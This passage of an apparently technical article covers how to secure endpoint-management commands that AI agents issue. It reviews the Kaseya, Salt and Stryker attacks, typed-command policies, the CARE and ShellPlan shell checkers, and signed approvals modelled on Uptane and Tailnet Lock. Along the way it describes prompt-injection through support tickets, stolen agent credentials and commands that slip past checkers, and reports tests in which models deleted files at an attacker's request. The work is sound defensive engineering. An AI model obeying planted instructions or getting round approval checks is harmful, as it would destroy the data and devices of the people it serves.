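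Patch My PC, for example, tells its customers to exclude its patching software from the access policy on apps so that it can keep publishing updates. Each access policy covers one type of resource, so this exclusion would not let the software order a wipe without approval. But a malicious application can also destroy data if the endpoint agent installs it with system privileges. A company whose AI agent stalls every night waiting for an approver will be tempted to exclude that agent too. Anyone who then stole the AI agent's credential, or misled it with a planted instruction, could use the exclusion.

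If an AI agent works through the account of an administrator who is also an approver, and can operate the admin centre in a signed-in browser, Intune might have no way to distinguish the agent's approval of a colleague's request from the administrator's own.

### What the endpoints accepted in the Kaseya and Salt attacks

In two earlier attacks, intruders got past the server check through flaws in the management software, without needing an administrator's account. The first involved Kaseya VSA, a management server that IT service providers use to manage their customers' computers. On 2 July 2021, criminals using the REvil ransomware exploited flaws in VSA servers that providers ran themselves. They bypassed the login and sent the managed machines a procedure disguised as a software update. The endpoint agents ran it with high privileges, and it disabled antivirus protections and encrypted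 files. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached fewer than 60 direct customers but up to 1,500 businesses that those customers served. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, closed hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working.

The endpoint agents accepted the procedure because the product is designed to run whatever the provider sends. A local list of permitted programs would have blocked the ransomware, but requiring a valid signature would not have, because the attackers had signed their program with a valid certificate in the name of an unrelated company. Antivirus protection was already weakened before the procedure disabled it, because Kaseya had advised customers to exempt the endpoint agent's working folders from scanning, and the ransomware arrived in one of those folders.

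The second case involved Salt, open-source software for administering large numbers of servers. Its management server is called the master, and its endpoint agents are called minions. In April 2020, the security company F-Secure disclosed that the master failed to authenticate callers to some of its internal functions, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2020-11651. Anyone who could reach the master over the network could make it publish commands to the minions, which usually run as root, the Linux account with full control of a machine. The developers released a fix before the details became public, but intruders were exploiting unpatched masters within days. Ghost, a publishing platform, discovered cryptocurrency-mining software on its servers after the miner overloaded their processors.

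The minions ran the commands because they came from the real master, and the minions could not check whether anyone with authority had requested them. Salt allows an administrator to disable groups of functions in a minion's own configuration. Disabling the functions that run shell commands would have blocked the most direct form of the attack on that minion. But an intruder could achieve much the same result by combining other Salt functions that write files and start services. Companies also often use Salt to manage the minions' configuration files, which would let an intruder at the master turn the disabled functions back on.

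The table shows how five endpoint rules would probably have affected each attack. The entries are judgements based on how the attacks worked, since nobody has repeated them against machines with such rules.

| Endpoint rule | Stryker | Kaseya VSA | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept commands only from the genuine server | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Scan for malware | No difference to the wipes | Little help, given the exemptions and disabled protections | Might have caught the mining software, but not the commands |
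| Run only listed operations and programs | No difference if the list includes wipes | Would have stopped the ransomware | Would have stopped shell commands, though other permitted functions could still cause harm |
| Require an approval signed outside the server | Would have stopped the wipes, if the intruders could not act as approvers | Would have stopped the procedure, if the rule covered software updates | Would have stopped any command that the rule covered |
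| Limit how often each machine accepts a command | No difference, because one wipe is enough | No difference, because one procedure is enough | Would have slowed only attacks that needed repeated commands |

The list of permitted operations works well against Kaseya's attackers but poorly against Stryker's, because a company that wants to be able to wipe lost laptops has to permit wiping. For operations that are both necessary and destructive, the endpoint needs evidence that the operation is legitimate on that particular occasion. Signed approvals can provide this evidence, but they would be a lot of work for an IT provider that runs dozens of different scripts a day. The provider might require them only for new scripts and let endpoints accept exact copies of scripts already approved.

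No endpoint rule would have prevented all the harm, because rules about which commands a laptop may run don't protect data that an intruder copies from a central system. The Salt master had a second flaw that exposed files stored on it. Handala claimed to have taken 50 terabytes of data from Stryker, though that figure comes only from the group.

### What carries over to AI agents

The endpoints in all three cases would have responded the same way if an AI agent had requested the commands. The potential scale is also the same, because a single request can reach thousands of machines before anyone can intervene. This kind of damage can also happen without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers.

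An AI agent also gives intruders another credential to steal. Before June 2026, an attacker with a stolen application credential that allowed device wipes could have used it without a second person's approval, even at a company that required such approval for its human administrators. This is still true of applications excluded from the approval requirement. CISA's advice to limit which actions each role can take, and on which devices, therefore applies to AI agents as much as to people. If the support agent's identity can act only on the 200 laptops in one office, stealing its credential does not endanger the other 4,800.

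The three attacks are much less informative about an AI agent's own mistakes. The intruders exploited flaws in the server's checks or obtained enough authority to pass them. A confused or misled AI agent with a narrow role has neither advantage, so a working server check would refuse its request to wipe 5,000 laptops. The agent is more likely to send a properly formed request to wipe the wrong laptop, and none of the attacks involved that kind of error. Every harmful command in them was deliberate, so they also provide no evidence of how often AI agents make such errors.

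The resemblance is much closer if a company gives its AI agent broad administrative power. An agent that can create accounts, edit access policies or publish scripts to every machine has much of the authority that the Stryker intruders reportedly had to acquire. An instruction planted in a support ticket could then lead to the same result without anyone stealing a password.

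## Writing a policy that both sides can enforce

The support agent in the example fleet needs to perform only its four tasks, but "restart services on one list" is not a rule that software can enforce. The management server and the laptop must reach the same decision about the same request, although they run different programs and have different information. This is much easier when the request is a short record with named fields than when it is a line of text for a shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

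### Turning tasks into typed commands

The company starts by listing what the agent has to do. Closed support tickets are a better source for this list than the management product's menu, which covers everything the product can do. Where technicians have been running scripts, the company has to work out what each script does and list that operation by name. "Run a script" should not be on the list, because that entry would permit everything the company left off.

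Each task then becomes a typed command. To restart the VPN, the AI agent fills in a record with the operation `restart_service`, the laptop number 2214 and the service `vpn-client`. The laptop already has the code that restarts a service, so it needs only the service's name. Jing uses these records so that the policy gate never has to parse shell syntax. *SoK* (2026), which surveys the attack surface of AI agents, also recommends typed actions and advises against raw shells. It recommends listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden, and rejecting any request that fails to parse.

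Every argument needs a schema, a precise description of the values it may take. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) gives an example from laboratory equipment, with schemas that set the names, types, units, default values and permitted numeric ranges of the arguments. The server validates each request before passing anything to the code that drives the instrument. If a request fails validation, the server returns an error naming the field and the constraint it broke.

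Those schemas also forbid unknown fields, which is especially important when two programs check the same request. Suppose a request to remove an application carries an extra field, `delete_user_data: true`. If the server ignores fields it does not recognise but the endpoint agent acts on them, the server will approve the request without checking that field, and the agent will delete the user's files along with the application.

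In the laptop example, most arguments can come from short lists. The company should identify each application by its exact package identifier, because a pattern such as "VPN*" might match a program that someone installs next year. It should identify laptops by a permanent enrolment number, since staff can rename a laptop or give its old name to another one.

A schema provides only bounded execution, which the laboratory paper distinguishes from safety. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states this guarantee more formally. Its policy consists of a finite set of action types, typed parameters, and a deterministic function that returns allow or deny without using a language model. If the function is correct and every action passes through it, no model output can cause an action that is outside the set or that the function denies. The guarantee covers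 only authorisation, so a request to restart the VPN on the wrong laptop can still satisfy every schema.

### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

The company next sorts the actions by whether the support desk could undo them and how many laptops they could reach. Restarts and wipes are easy to classify. Removing an application falls between them, because the support desk can reinstall it on one laptop in minutes but might need weeks to do so on 3,000. Log collection is harder to classify because it leaves the laptop unchanged, but nobody can undo the disclosure once the wrong person has read a log. The company should therefore limit which logs the agent can collect.

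*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) builds reversibility into a policy gate with three outcomes: allow, ask and block. The gate allows an action only when it has evidence for every required condition, and it asks when the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible. In the laptop fleet, a restart request with no ticket number could therefore go to a technician, while a wipe request without one should fail immediately. Even a complete wipe request should need human approval, but approval should not make up for missing evidence, because a tired approver may let a poorly documented request through.

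Both sides refuse anything the policy does not list. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this default in 1975 because people then tend to notice mistakes. If the company forgets to list a service, a technician soon complains, but an unnecessary permission can go unnoticed for years.

### A policy for the 5,000 laptops

The following policy covers the support agent's four tasks. The numerical limits are examples, and a real company would base its own on its ticket volumes.

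| Operation | Arguments checked by both sides | Conditions checked by the server | Conditions checked by the laptop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `collect_logs` | One laptop number; log is `vpn`, `wifi` or `updates`; period is 1 to 24 hours | Open ticket for this laptop; at most 50 laptops a day | The number is its own | Allow |
| `restart_service` | One laptop number; service is `vpn-client`, `wifi` or `print-spooler` | Open ticket for this laptop; at most 20 laptops an hour | The number is its own; no restart of this service in the past 10 minutes | Allow |
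| `remove_application` | One laptop number; application is one of 30 package identifiers | Open ticket for this laptop; at most 10 laptops an hour | The number is its own; the application is not in use | Allow |
| `wipe_laptop` | One laptop number; one ticket number | The ticket reports this laptop lost or stolen; at most 3 laptops a day | The number is its own; a valid signed approval covers this wipe | Ask a person |
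| Anything else | | | | Refuse |

In an example of an allowed request, an AI agent responds to a ticket about the VPN repeatedly dropping on laptop 2214 by asking to restart `vpn-client` there. The server finds the operation and the service on its lists, an open ticket for that laptop, and only four restarts in the past hour, so it sends the record to the laptop. The laptop checks the operation and arguments against its own copy of the policy. It also confirms that its number is 2214 and that it hasn't restarted the service recently, then restarts it.

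The VPN still drops, and the model attributes this to the laptop's security software. It issues a command to remove that software, which is not among the 30 permitted applications. The server rejects the command and returns the reason, and the AI agent passes the ticket to a technician. If an intruder at the server sent the same command, the laptop would reject it under the same rule.

**A request sent for approval.** A week later the laptop's owner reports it stolen, and the AI agent asks to wipe it, citing the new ticket. The server confirms that the ticket concerns laptop 2214 and reports a theft, then asks a person to approve the wipe. The server sends the laptop the command with a signed approval that the laptop can verify.

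If the model had written 2241 in the wipe request, the server would have refused the request because the ticket is for laptop 2214. This comparison works only if the ticket has the right number, so the company should fill it in from its equipment register instead of relying on what the owner typed.

### Why command text is hard to judge

Some support desks will need more than four operations, and the quickest way to add more is to let the AI agent write shell commands. But a line of shell text is a small program, and its effect can depend on the current folder, the values of variables, the other programs it starts and the shell that interprets it. A checker has to account for all of these before the command runs.

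The checker and the shell also interpret the line separately. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested the checkers in eight coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's machine, and found that every checker approved some commands whose effects broke the policy. A second check would add a third interpretation, since the server's checker, the laptop's checker and the laptop's shell would each parse the same text. If both checkers used the same parser, they would interpret the text the same way, but the shell could still interpret it differently.

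Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, proposes allowing a command to run without a person's approval only if the checker interprets it exactly as every supported shell would. He lists this as a requirement that his own software does not yet meet.

Even checking whether a command is valid requires detailed knowledge of each program. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) ran a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Checking syntax and whether the program existed caught half the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from checking options, where the checker depended on what each tool's help text covered. The errors made commands invalid rather than harmful, and harm is harder to detect because a harmful command can be valid.

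Li's remedy is to interpret the text only once. His program, ShellPlan, converts a command into a typed plan, checks the plan, and runs it directly without a shell. In an experiment with ten models, none of 90 attack runs succeeded, compared with 62 without a check. The agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks, down from 93. Most of the loss came from the four smaller models and from tasks designed to use shell features that ShellPlan does not support. In a separate test, ShellPlan did not automatically approve 7.45% of harmless read-only commands.

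### CARE, a checker for shell commands

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take the other approach and try to judge shell text as the AI agent wrote it. CARE first rewrites a command into a standard form, removing wrappers and simple disguises without running anything. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for the kind of program it runs, the file paths it touches, its resemblance to 139 known dangerous patterns, and its structure. A weighted sum combines them:

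score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. Between those values it issues a warning. Strong evidence of danger turns the warning into a denial, and a language model decides the remaining cases.

One of the researchers' examples is a harmless command that copies a folder of finished software to another machine. It scores 0.40 for its program, 0.75 for its pattern and 0 for the rest, giving a total of 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. The language model classified it as safe, and the copy went ahead. The same command could be theft if an attacker owned the other machine, and the command's text does not show who owns it. With a typed command, the company could avoid this problem by listing the permitted destinations in advance.

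On a test set of 549 commands, CARE caught 167 of 220 dangerous ones (75.9%) and wrongly blocked 3 of 329 safe ones (0.9%), averaging 2.32 milliseconds per command. A language model that judged every command by itself caught 67.3% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 11.3% of the safe ones. Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, caught more dangerous commands (82.3%) but blocked nearly half of the safe ones. For a checker that has to work with free text, CARE offers a good balance between catching dangerous commands and allowing safe ones.

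CARE did worse on 600 commands that a language model had written in response to attack instructions. In an isolated environment, 74.8% of the commands succeeded with no guard and 52.5% with CARE. With CARE's language model stage turned off and every warning treated as a denial, 37.3% succeeded. The model had approved commands that the fixed rules had flagged, perhaps because the same model had written the attacks. For a fleet that runs commands unattended, the version without the model looks safer, although it blocked twice as many safe commands in the main test.

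Liu and colleagues also estimate that, at these rates, if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of the dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 safe ones. Missing 24 might be tolerable on a programmer's test machine with backups, but on the laptop fleet, one missed command could erase a disk, or many disks if the server sent it to every laptop.

CARE also judges one command at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up over several commands. It was designed for Bash and similar shells on Linux, but many company laptops run Windows. When the researchers rewrapped 65 dangerous commands for three other shells, CARE changed its decision on seven commands for each shell. It also needs to resolve home folders and symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The laptop has the information to do this, but the server usually does not, so the same checker might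 reach different decisions in the two places.

For the support agent, typed commands are the better choice because its tasks are repetitive and the company can list them. Their main drawback is that someone has to write and maintain an operation for each new task. CARE suits work that nobody can list in advance, such as software development, and the CARE paper recommends using it alongside a sandbox and other protections.

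### What would have to move to the endpoint

Koutidis and colleagues built a system that uses typed commands only between the model and the server. The server checks the model's typed request and uses a template to turn it into a finished command line. It then sends that line to an endpoint agent that the paper calls "thin", so every check happens on the server.

Copying the server's rules to the endpoint would not correct the model's choices. In the live test, all 36 correct proposals responded to password guessing, and each of the five proposals for the other two attacks contained an error. An endpoint check with the same list and schemas would have rejected only the one malformed process target, as the server's validator would.

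The proxy that screens the model's inputs and outputs is poorly suited to being duplicated on every laptop, because each harmless entry needs three model calls in a row. Ten of the 11 hostile entries it missed were requests from one public collection that it classified as ambiguous, and the other used look-alike letters. Having a smaller model screen the entries first cut the 14-second delay to a median of 0.18 seconds, but detection fell from 94.5% to 58.0%. Adding a filter of fixed rules instead raised detection slightly, to 95.0%, and left the delay almost unchanged. The checks on actions and arguments need no model, so a laptop could repeat them quickly.

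For those checks to become a second line of enforcement, the server would have to send the chosen action and its argument instead of a finished command line. Each endpoint would need its own copies of the closed list, the argument schemas and the templates. It would validate the request, build the command itself and, where possible, call the operating system without a shell.

Moving only the list of permitted programs would achieve much less. The firewall program has to be on that list because the system uses it to block addresses, so an intruder at the server could use it to cut a machine off from its source of security updates. An endpoint that received a typed request could check the address against a list of addresses it must never block.

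The "custom script" action needs particular care because the server builds these scripts from templates, and an endpoint that accepted the finished script would also accept an intruder's script under the same label. To prevent this, the endpoint would have to store the approved templates and accept only a template's name and arguments. It would then no longer be thin, and the company would have to distribute every new template to every machine. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their closed list already favours containment over repair, and that patching or undoing a configuration change would require a longer list or human approval.

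### Dividing the rules between server and laptop

The server and the laptop can both check anything in the request itself, namely the operation, its arguments and the target. The rules for these checks should be the same on both, although the target check differs slightly. The server confirms that laptop 2214 belongs to the company, and the laptop confirms that it is laptop 2214. If the server sends a command for 2214 to another laptop by mistake, that laptop rejects it.

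Only the server has the ticket and can count commands across the fleet. In Koutidis and colleagues' system, the server limits the number of actions in each cycle and enforces a waiting period before repeating an action against the same target. The server can also keep a history of the AI agent's session. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that has read confidential material and should then be blocked from sending data outside the company later in the session.

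More broadly, that paper objects to letting each side decide for itself. It favours one central decision, made with the full context and carried out by the endpoint and other controls, over several independent decisions made with partial context. This is a sound reason to keep rules about tickets and session history on the server. It is a weaker reason to keep every rule there, because a laptop doesn't need ticket or session history to check whether a request to remove its security software is on the list.

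The laptop can check who is currently signed in, whether an application is open and whether a disk is nearly full, while the server has only the laptop's last report. This matters for a request to stop a process, because operating systems identify running processes by number and can reuse a number after a process ends. In the live test, 19 to 58 seconds passed between an alert and the proposed action, long enough for a process to end and another to take its number. The server can check that "4312" is a well-formed process number, but only the laptop can check that process 4312 is still the program named in the alert. The typed command should therefore include the program's name as well as the process number.

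An intruder who controls the server can ignore any rule that only the server applies. In the example policy, these rules are the ticket checks and the limits on how many laptops a command may reach. The company may accept this risk for restarts and removals because the support desk can repair the damage. For wipes, the laptop needs evidence from a source other than the server.

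## Proving to the endpoint what was approved

The encrypted connection to the server can't prove to an endpoint that a command was approved, because an intruder who controls the server uses the same connection and certificate. Laptop 2214 therefore can't distinguish a wipe command the intruder invented from one a manager approved.

Tailscale's *Tailnet Lock white paper* describes the same problem in a VPN. Customers' machines connect directly to each other and encrypt everything they exchange. Tailscale's coordination server cannot read that traffic, but it gives each machine the others' public keys. An attacker who took over the server could distribute their own keys instead, and the machines would then set up encrypted connections to the attacker.

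The laptop therefore needs a statement that the management server cannot produce by itself. The approver can provide one by digitally signing it with a private key. The laptop checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures.

Some systems instead use HMAC, which uses one secret key both to create and to check a tag. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, uses HMAC tags to protect an AI agent's stored instructions, and notes that, unlike true signatures, they are not publicly verifiable. If all 5,000 laptops in a fleet shared one HMAC key, anyone who extracted it from one laptop could forge approvals for the other 4,999. With signatures, every laptop can hold the same public key, because extracting that key doesn't let anyone forge approvals.

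### The fields of a signed approval

An approval to wipe laptop 2214 could contain the fields below. The signature covers all of them, so changing any field makes it invalid.

| Field | Example | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Type of statement | Command approval | Passing off some other signed document as an approval |
| Digest of the command | SHA-256 of its exact bytes | Alteration of the command after approval |
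| Target machine | Enrolment number 2214 | Redirection to another laptop |
| Operation | `wipe_laptop` | Attaching the approval to a different kind of action |
| Policy version | 37 | Use of an approval given under rules the company has since changed |
| Validity period | Tuesday 14:00 to Wednesday 14:00 | Late delivery |
| One-time number | A long random number | Replay within the validity period |

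The digest is a short, fixed-length value computed from the command. Changing one byte produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second command with the same SHA-256 digest. If the command runs a script, the digest has to cover the script's contents as well as its name.

The digest must cover the record's exact bytes because two programs can interpret the same record differently. For example, if two fields have the same name, one program may use the first while another uses the last. Tailscale chose a strict encoding for its signed messages because small differences in how programs treat unrecognised fields had caused security bugs in other formats. The laptop can avoid most of these mismatches by hashing the bytes as they arrive, then parsing those same bytes and running only the result.

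A wipe command already contains the laptop's number, so the digest alone would prevent an intruder from changing 2214 to 2241. The target field is needed for commands that do not name a machine. A script that removes an old printer driver has the same bytes on every laptop, so without a target field one approval would be valid on all 5,000. The operation field mainly helps the approver, who cannot tell a wipe from a restart from the digest alone.

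In the earlier example of a laptop lost on Monday and found on Thursday, the validity period prevents an unnecessary wipe. If the manager's approval on Tuesday lasts 24 hours, the laptop rejects the command on Thursday. The company could also send a cancellation, but an intruder at the server could withhold it, whereas expiry needs no message. However, a thief who keeps the laptop switched off for two days also avoids the wipe, so someone has to sign a new approval each day until the laptop reconnects.

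### What the laptop checks, and in what order

When the command and its approval arrive, the laptop would take these steps:

1. Read both records, up to a fixed size limit.
2. Verify the signature with a public key already stored on the laptop. If the policy requires several signatures, count the valid ones from different keys.
3. Confirm that the record is a command approval and names this laptop.
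4. Compute the digest of the command's bytes and compare it with the digest in the approval.
5. Parse those bytes, then check the operation and arguments against the approval and the laptop's own policy. Confirm that the policy version is the current one.
6. Confirm that the validity period has started and has not ended.
7. Confirm that the one-time number is new, and save it to disk as used.
8. Run the command and report the result.

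If a step fails or the laptop cannot complete it, the laptop refuses the command. The laptop applies the policy check in step 5 even when the signature is valid because, as Safin and colleagues' experiment showed, a thief with the approval key can sign anything.

The laptop checks the signature early so that an attacker without a trusted key cannot exploit bugs in the more complicated code that runs later. Tailscale does the same for the same reason.

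Step 6 is easy to get wrong. Leong's program calculated the age of each record and rejected any older than 300 seconds, but a record dated 600 seconds in the future had a negative age and passed. An attacker would have needed the signing key to exploit this mistake. Leong fixed it by rejecting records dated more than five seconds ahead. The laptop also needs a clock that the management server cannot set. Otherwise, an intruder at the server could turn the clock back and revive an expired approval.

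In step 7, the laptop records the number before it runs the command, and it must look up and save the number in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies of the command arriving together could both find the number unused. Tailscale's security bulletin *TS-2025-007* (2025) describes a similar race condition, in which customers' automated systems could register several machines with a one-off key. Tailscale's logs lacked the detail to show whether this had happened. Because the laptop records the number first, a power cut between steps 7 and 8 uses up the approval without running the command. Someone must then sign a new approval, which is better than running a destructive command twice.

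Wiping a laptop also erases its list of used numbers. If the support desk recovers laptop 2214 and enrols it again that afternoon under the same enrolment number, an intruder could replay the morning's approval and wipe it again. The company can prevent this by giving the laptop a new enrolment number each time it enrols.

### Who holds the signing key

These checks show only that someone with access to the private key signed the approval. How much an intruder at the management server gains depends on where the company keeps that key.

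| Key holder | What an intruder at the management server can obtain |
|---|---|
| Management server | An approval for any wipe, and so the loss of all 5,000 laptops |
| Separate approval service | Only the approvals that the service's own rules allow |
| One person with a hardware key | Only the approvals that the intruder can trick that person into signing |
| Two of three people, each with a hardware key | Only the approvals that the intruder can trick two people into signing |

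In each case, the intruder can also hold back a signed approval and deliver it any time before it expires.

**The management server.** A server's signature protects a command only after it leaves the server. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that appears to have this limit. Language models write small programs that run on devices such as the Raspberry Pi, and a main machine sends each device signed commands. When the main machine moves a hand-written program to a device, the device checks the code against a hash in the signed command. This would expose tampering in transit, but whoever controls the main machine can presumably get harmful code signed. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the checks even closer to the AI agent. The program that runs the model issues tokens limited by time and number of uses, checks them itself, and uses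 HMAC to detect tampering with tools. *SAFEHARNESS* assumes that an attacker cannot modify that program.

The approval service should run on different machines from the management server, under different administrators. An intruder on the management server can still send it requests, so it protects little if it signs whatever the server submits. It needs to read the theft report directly from the ticket system and keep its own count of wipes.

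That count fixes a weakness in the example policy, where only the management server enforces the limit of three wipes a day. If every laptop requires the approval service's signature, and the service signs at most three wipes a day, the limit still holds if the server is breached. An attacker might wipe three laptops a day until someone noticed, instead of 5,000 in one night.

A person can approve a command with a hardware key, a small device that stores a private key and signs when its owner touches it. An intruder elsewhere on the network cannot copy the private key, but may be able to trick the owner into signing the wrong command. Most hardware keys have no screen, so the owner relies on a computer to display the request. If the management server supplies the approval page, an intruder who controls the server could make the page show laptop 2214 while submitting 2241 for signature. A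 separate program on the approver's computer should therefore display the approval's fields and send exactly those fields to the key.

An approval can require signatures from several people. If *m* of *n* key holders must sign, an attacker needs *m* keys, and the company can lose *n* − *m* keys and still issue approvals. With two of three, an attacker can't wipe a laptop with one stolen key, and the company can still wipe one after losing a key. This holds only if the keys are separate in practice, and they aren't if one administrator can replace all three.

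People can sign a few wipes a day, but they cannot sign every restart an AI agent requests. The company could leave restarts to the policy alone, use the approval service for removals, and require two people to sign wipes.

The public keys also need protection. If laptops accept new public keys from the management server without further evidence, an intruder on that server can install their own key and sign commands with it. Two systems already in use, one for vehicles and one for private networks, deal with this problem as part of a larger design.

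### Uptane: two repositories for one vehicle

Uptane is a standard for securing software updates to road vehicles. A vehicle contains many small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which operate parts such as the brakes and door locks. Usually one of them, the Primary, downloads updates and passes them to the others, the Secondaries. Uptane aims to force an attacker to compromise at least two parts of the update system to defeat it.

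The manufacturer therefore runs two repositories. The Image repository stores the software files, called images, with signed descriptions of them. People mostly control it and change it fairly rarely. The Director repository is an automated online service that selects the images each vehicle should install. It uses a database of vehicles and their ECUs to produce signed instructions for each vehicle on demand.

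Suppose a supplier signs a new software image for a brake controller, and the manufacturer adds it to the Image repository. When a car reports its installed software, the Director signs an instruction that gives the new image's filename, length and hashes, and the serial number of the ECU that should install it. The Primary then performs full verification by checking the signatures, expiry dates and version numbers from both repositories, and confirming that both give the same filename, length and hashes for the image. Before installation, the ECU also checks the received image against the hashes.

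An intruder who controls only the Director cannot make a Primary accept new software, because the Image repository has no matching signed description. Uptane recommends that both repositories also sign a list of compatible hardware and a release counter that increases with each version. These stop the intruder from making an ECU install an image for different hardware or return to an older version. The intruder can still withhold updates or choose which genuine images each car receives.

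Some Secondaries lack the memory or processing power for full verification. Uptane lets them do partial verification, in which they check the time and the Director's signed description of the image but not the Image repository's. They rely on the Primary to compare the two descriptions. An attacker who controlled both the Director and a car's Primary could therefore install any software on those Secondaries. Laptops have ample processing power, so a company copying this design would have no reason to accept the weaker check.

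Uptane also has a procedure for replacing keys. Each repository has a signed Root file that lists its trusted public keys and the number of signatures required for each purpose. A new Root file needs enough signatures from the keys in the old file and enough from the keys in the new one. An ECU that has been offline checks each new version in order against the one before it. Laptops could accept new approval keys in the same way, and the management server would only deliver the file.

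The standard's guarantees assume that an attacker does not control both repositories and that each ECU has a secure source of time. The standard does not cover physical tampering, attacks on the systems that build the software, or malware in a package that the manufacturer has signed. An attacker who can block network traffic can prevent updates altogether.

Uptane's design would work well for scripts. A company could have people sign each maintenance script once, with a key kept offline, and let the management server choose which laptops run it and when. An intruder at the server could then misuse approved scripts but not introduce a new one. Wipes are a poor fit because the harm comes from choosing the wrong laptops, and Uptane leaves that choice to the Director.

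Replay also matters less for vehicle updates than for commands. An ECU rejects instructions with a version number lower than the last one it accepted, but it can accept the same version again because reinstalling the same software does little damage. A second restart or wipe can do real damage, so the laptop needs a one-time number.

### Tailnet Lock: signatures the provider cannot make

Tailnet Lock protects Tailscale's customers from the company's own coordination server. Customers choose at least two of their machines as signing nodes, which keep their private keys locally. Every machine keeps a list of the trusted public keys. When a new machine joins, someone must sign its key on a signing node, and the other machines won't connect to it without a valid signature. The coordination server distributes the signatures but cannot create them.

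The server also delivers changes to the list of trusted keys. Each change must be signed with a key already on the list and contain the hash of the previous change, so the changes form a chain. Each machine checks the signature before updating its list. Switching Tailnet Lock off requires a disablement secret, a long password that the customer receives during set-up. Without that requirement, an intruder at the coordination server could switch Tailnet Lock off.

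Tailscale's documentation, *Tailnet Lock*, says customers can choose to give one of these secrets to the company's support staff. The lock can then still be turned off if a customer loses the others, but the customer has to trust Tailscale with the ability to do so.

One trusted key can admit a machine or change the list, so an attacker who steals a single key can add machines and try to remove the other keys. To recover, the customer creates a competing change that branches off before the theft, and several signing nodes sign it. Each key has a numerical weight. Every machine adds up the weights behind each branch and follows the heavier one, which also cancels the machines that the stolen key admitted. Recovering from three stolen keys takes four rounds of co-signing, according to the documentation.

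Cancelling a signature can remove an attacker's machine from the network, although it cannot recover data the attacker has already read. It would not undo a wipe, which is one reason to require two signatures before a wipe even though Tailscale needs only one to admit a machine.

Tailscale lists other limits. A compromised coordination server can still cut connections by withholding keys or distributing a policy that denies all access. Each machine also gets its first list of trusted keys from that server, an arrangement known as trust on first use, so an intruder who already controlled the server could supply a false list. Administrators can check the list on each machine afterwards. The company could avoid this problem by installing the approval keys on the laptops during set-up, before the laptops have any contact with the management server.

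Tailnet Lock also supports pre-signed keys, which let an administrator approve machines in advance. Tailscale's *TS-2025-005* (2025) warns that a thief could use one to register machines with no further signature. A pre-signed key resembles an approval with the target field left blank. Because it isn't tied to a particular machine, it saves work but is dangerous to lose.

In November 2025, Tailscale disclosed a more basic failure. Each machine normally saves the list of trusted keys in a directory on disk. Tailscale's *TS-2025-008* (2025) reports that machines without such a directory skipped the signature check instead of refusing connections, even when Tailnet Lock was switched on. The flaw had been present since Tailnet Lock's introduction. Two machines could connect improperly only if both lacked the directory, and Tailscale found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. A laptop that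 cannot read its approval keys or its record of used numbers should fail closed, which means refusing the command.

### Tests of signatures and tokens with AI agents

Neither Uptane nor Tailnet Lock involves an AI agent. Leong tested similar mechanisms with language models that could delete files and that read instructions from a stored memory, where an attacker might plant a false one. In the paper's October 2026 revision, Leong corrects several claims and warns against citing the first version for its headline results. The revision comes without code or data.

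In the paper's test with 3,750 attack trials and 750 harmless ones, attacks succeeded in 18.5% of trials without a defence and in 0.0% with every defence active. The second figure looks better than it is because, as Leong cautions, the defence worked by filtering on source labels. The researcher had labelled the source of each instruction in advance, and the program blocked some sources before calling the model, so it never had to verify a signature. It also blocked every harmless request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool, so a support agent behind such a filter could not do its job.

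A second experiment did verify HMAC tags. Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a sandbox with real files. In 750 trials, the program received a record that was forged, altered, expired, already used or unsigned, and rejected every one before calling the model. Leong describes this as a test that the code works correctly, not a measure of resistance to a determined attacker, because a correct HMAC check always rejects a false tag. In an earlier test, the program also rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token. Each attempt came immediately after the first use, within a single process, so the result does not cover simultaneous requests.

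The remaining 600 trials tested capability tokens. In 300 of them, the program issued a token that permitted deletion only inside one folder, never showed it to the model, and compared it with each deletion the model requested. In the other 300 it issued no token, and none of the 127 privileged calls the models attempted went through. In the trials with a token, all 83 of the models' attempts to delete something outside the folder failed. In 34 of these, the path led through a symbolic link inside the folder to files elsewhere. A check of the path's text alone would have allowed all 34, but the program refused them because it followed the link before checking the path.

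Legitimate deletions succeeded in 120 of 150 trials. Most failures happened because an output length limit cut off Claude's requests, and raising the limit increased the number of successes to 144.

The tokens did not prevent harm inside the permitted folder. In 42 trials, a correctly signed record contained an attacker's request to delete something there, and the model carried out a deletion in 31 of them. Every check had worked, but a token for a whole folder permits deletions an attacker requests as well as those the owner wants. A token that let the support agent wipe any laptop for the rest of the day would have the same weakness, so each approval should be valid for a single use of one command on one laptop.

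## Limits the endpoint sets for itself

Anyone who steals the approvers' keys can sign any wipe, and every laptop will accept the signature. The laptop can still limit the damage with its own rules. It can perform only the operations on a local list, cap how often it performs each one, and wait or ask someone before doing anything destructive. It can also run each operation with so few privileges that the operating system blocks most misuse.

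### Local command lists in existing tools

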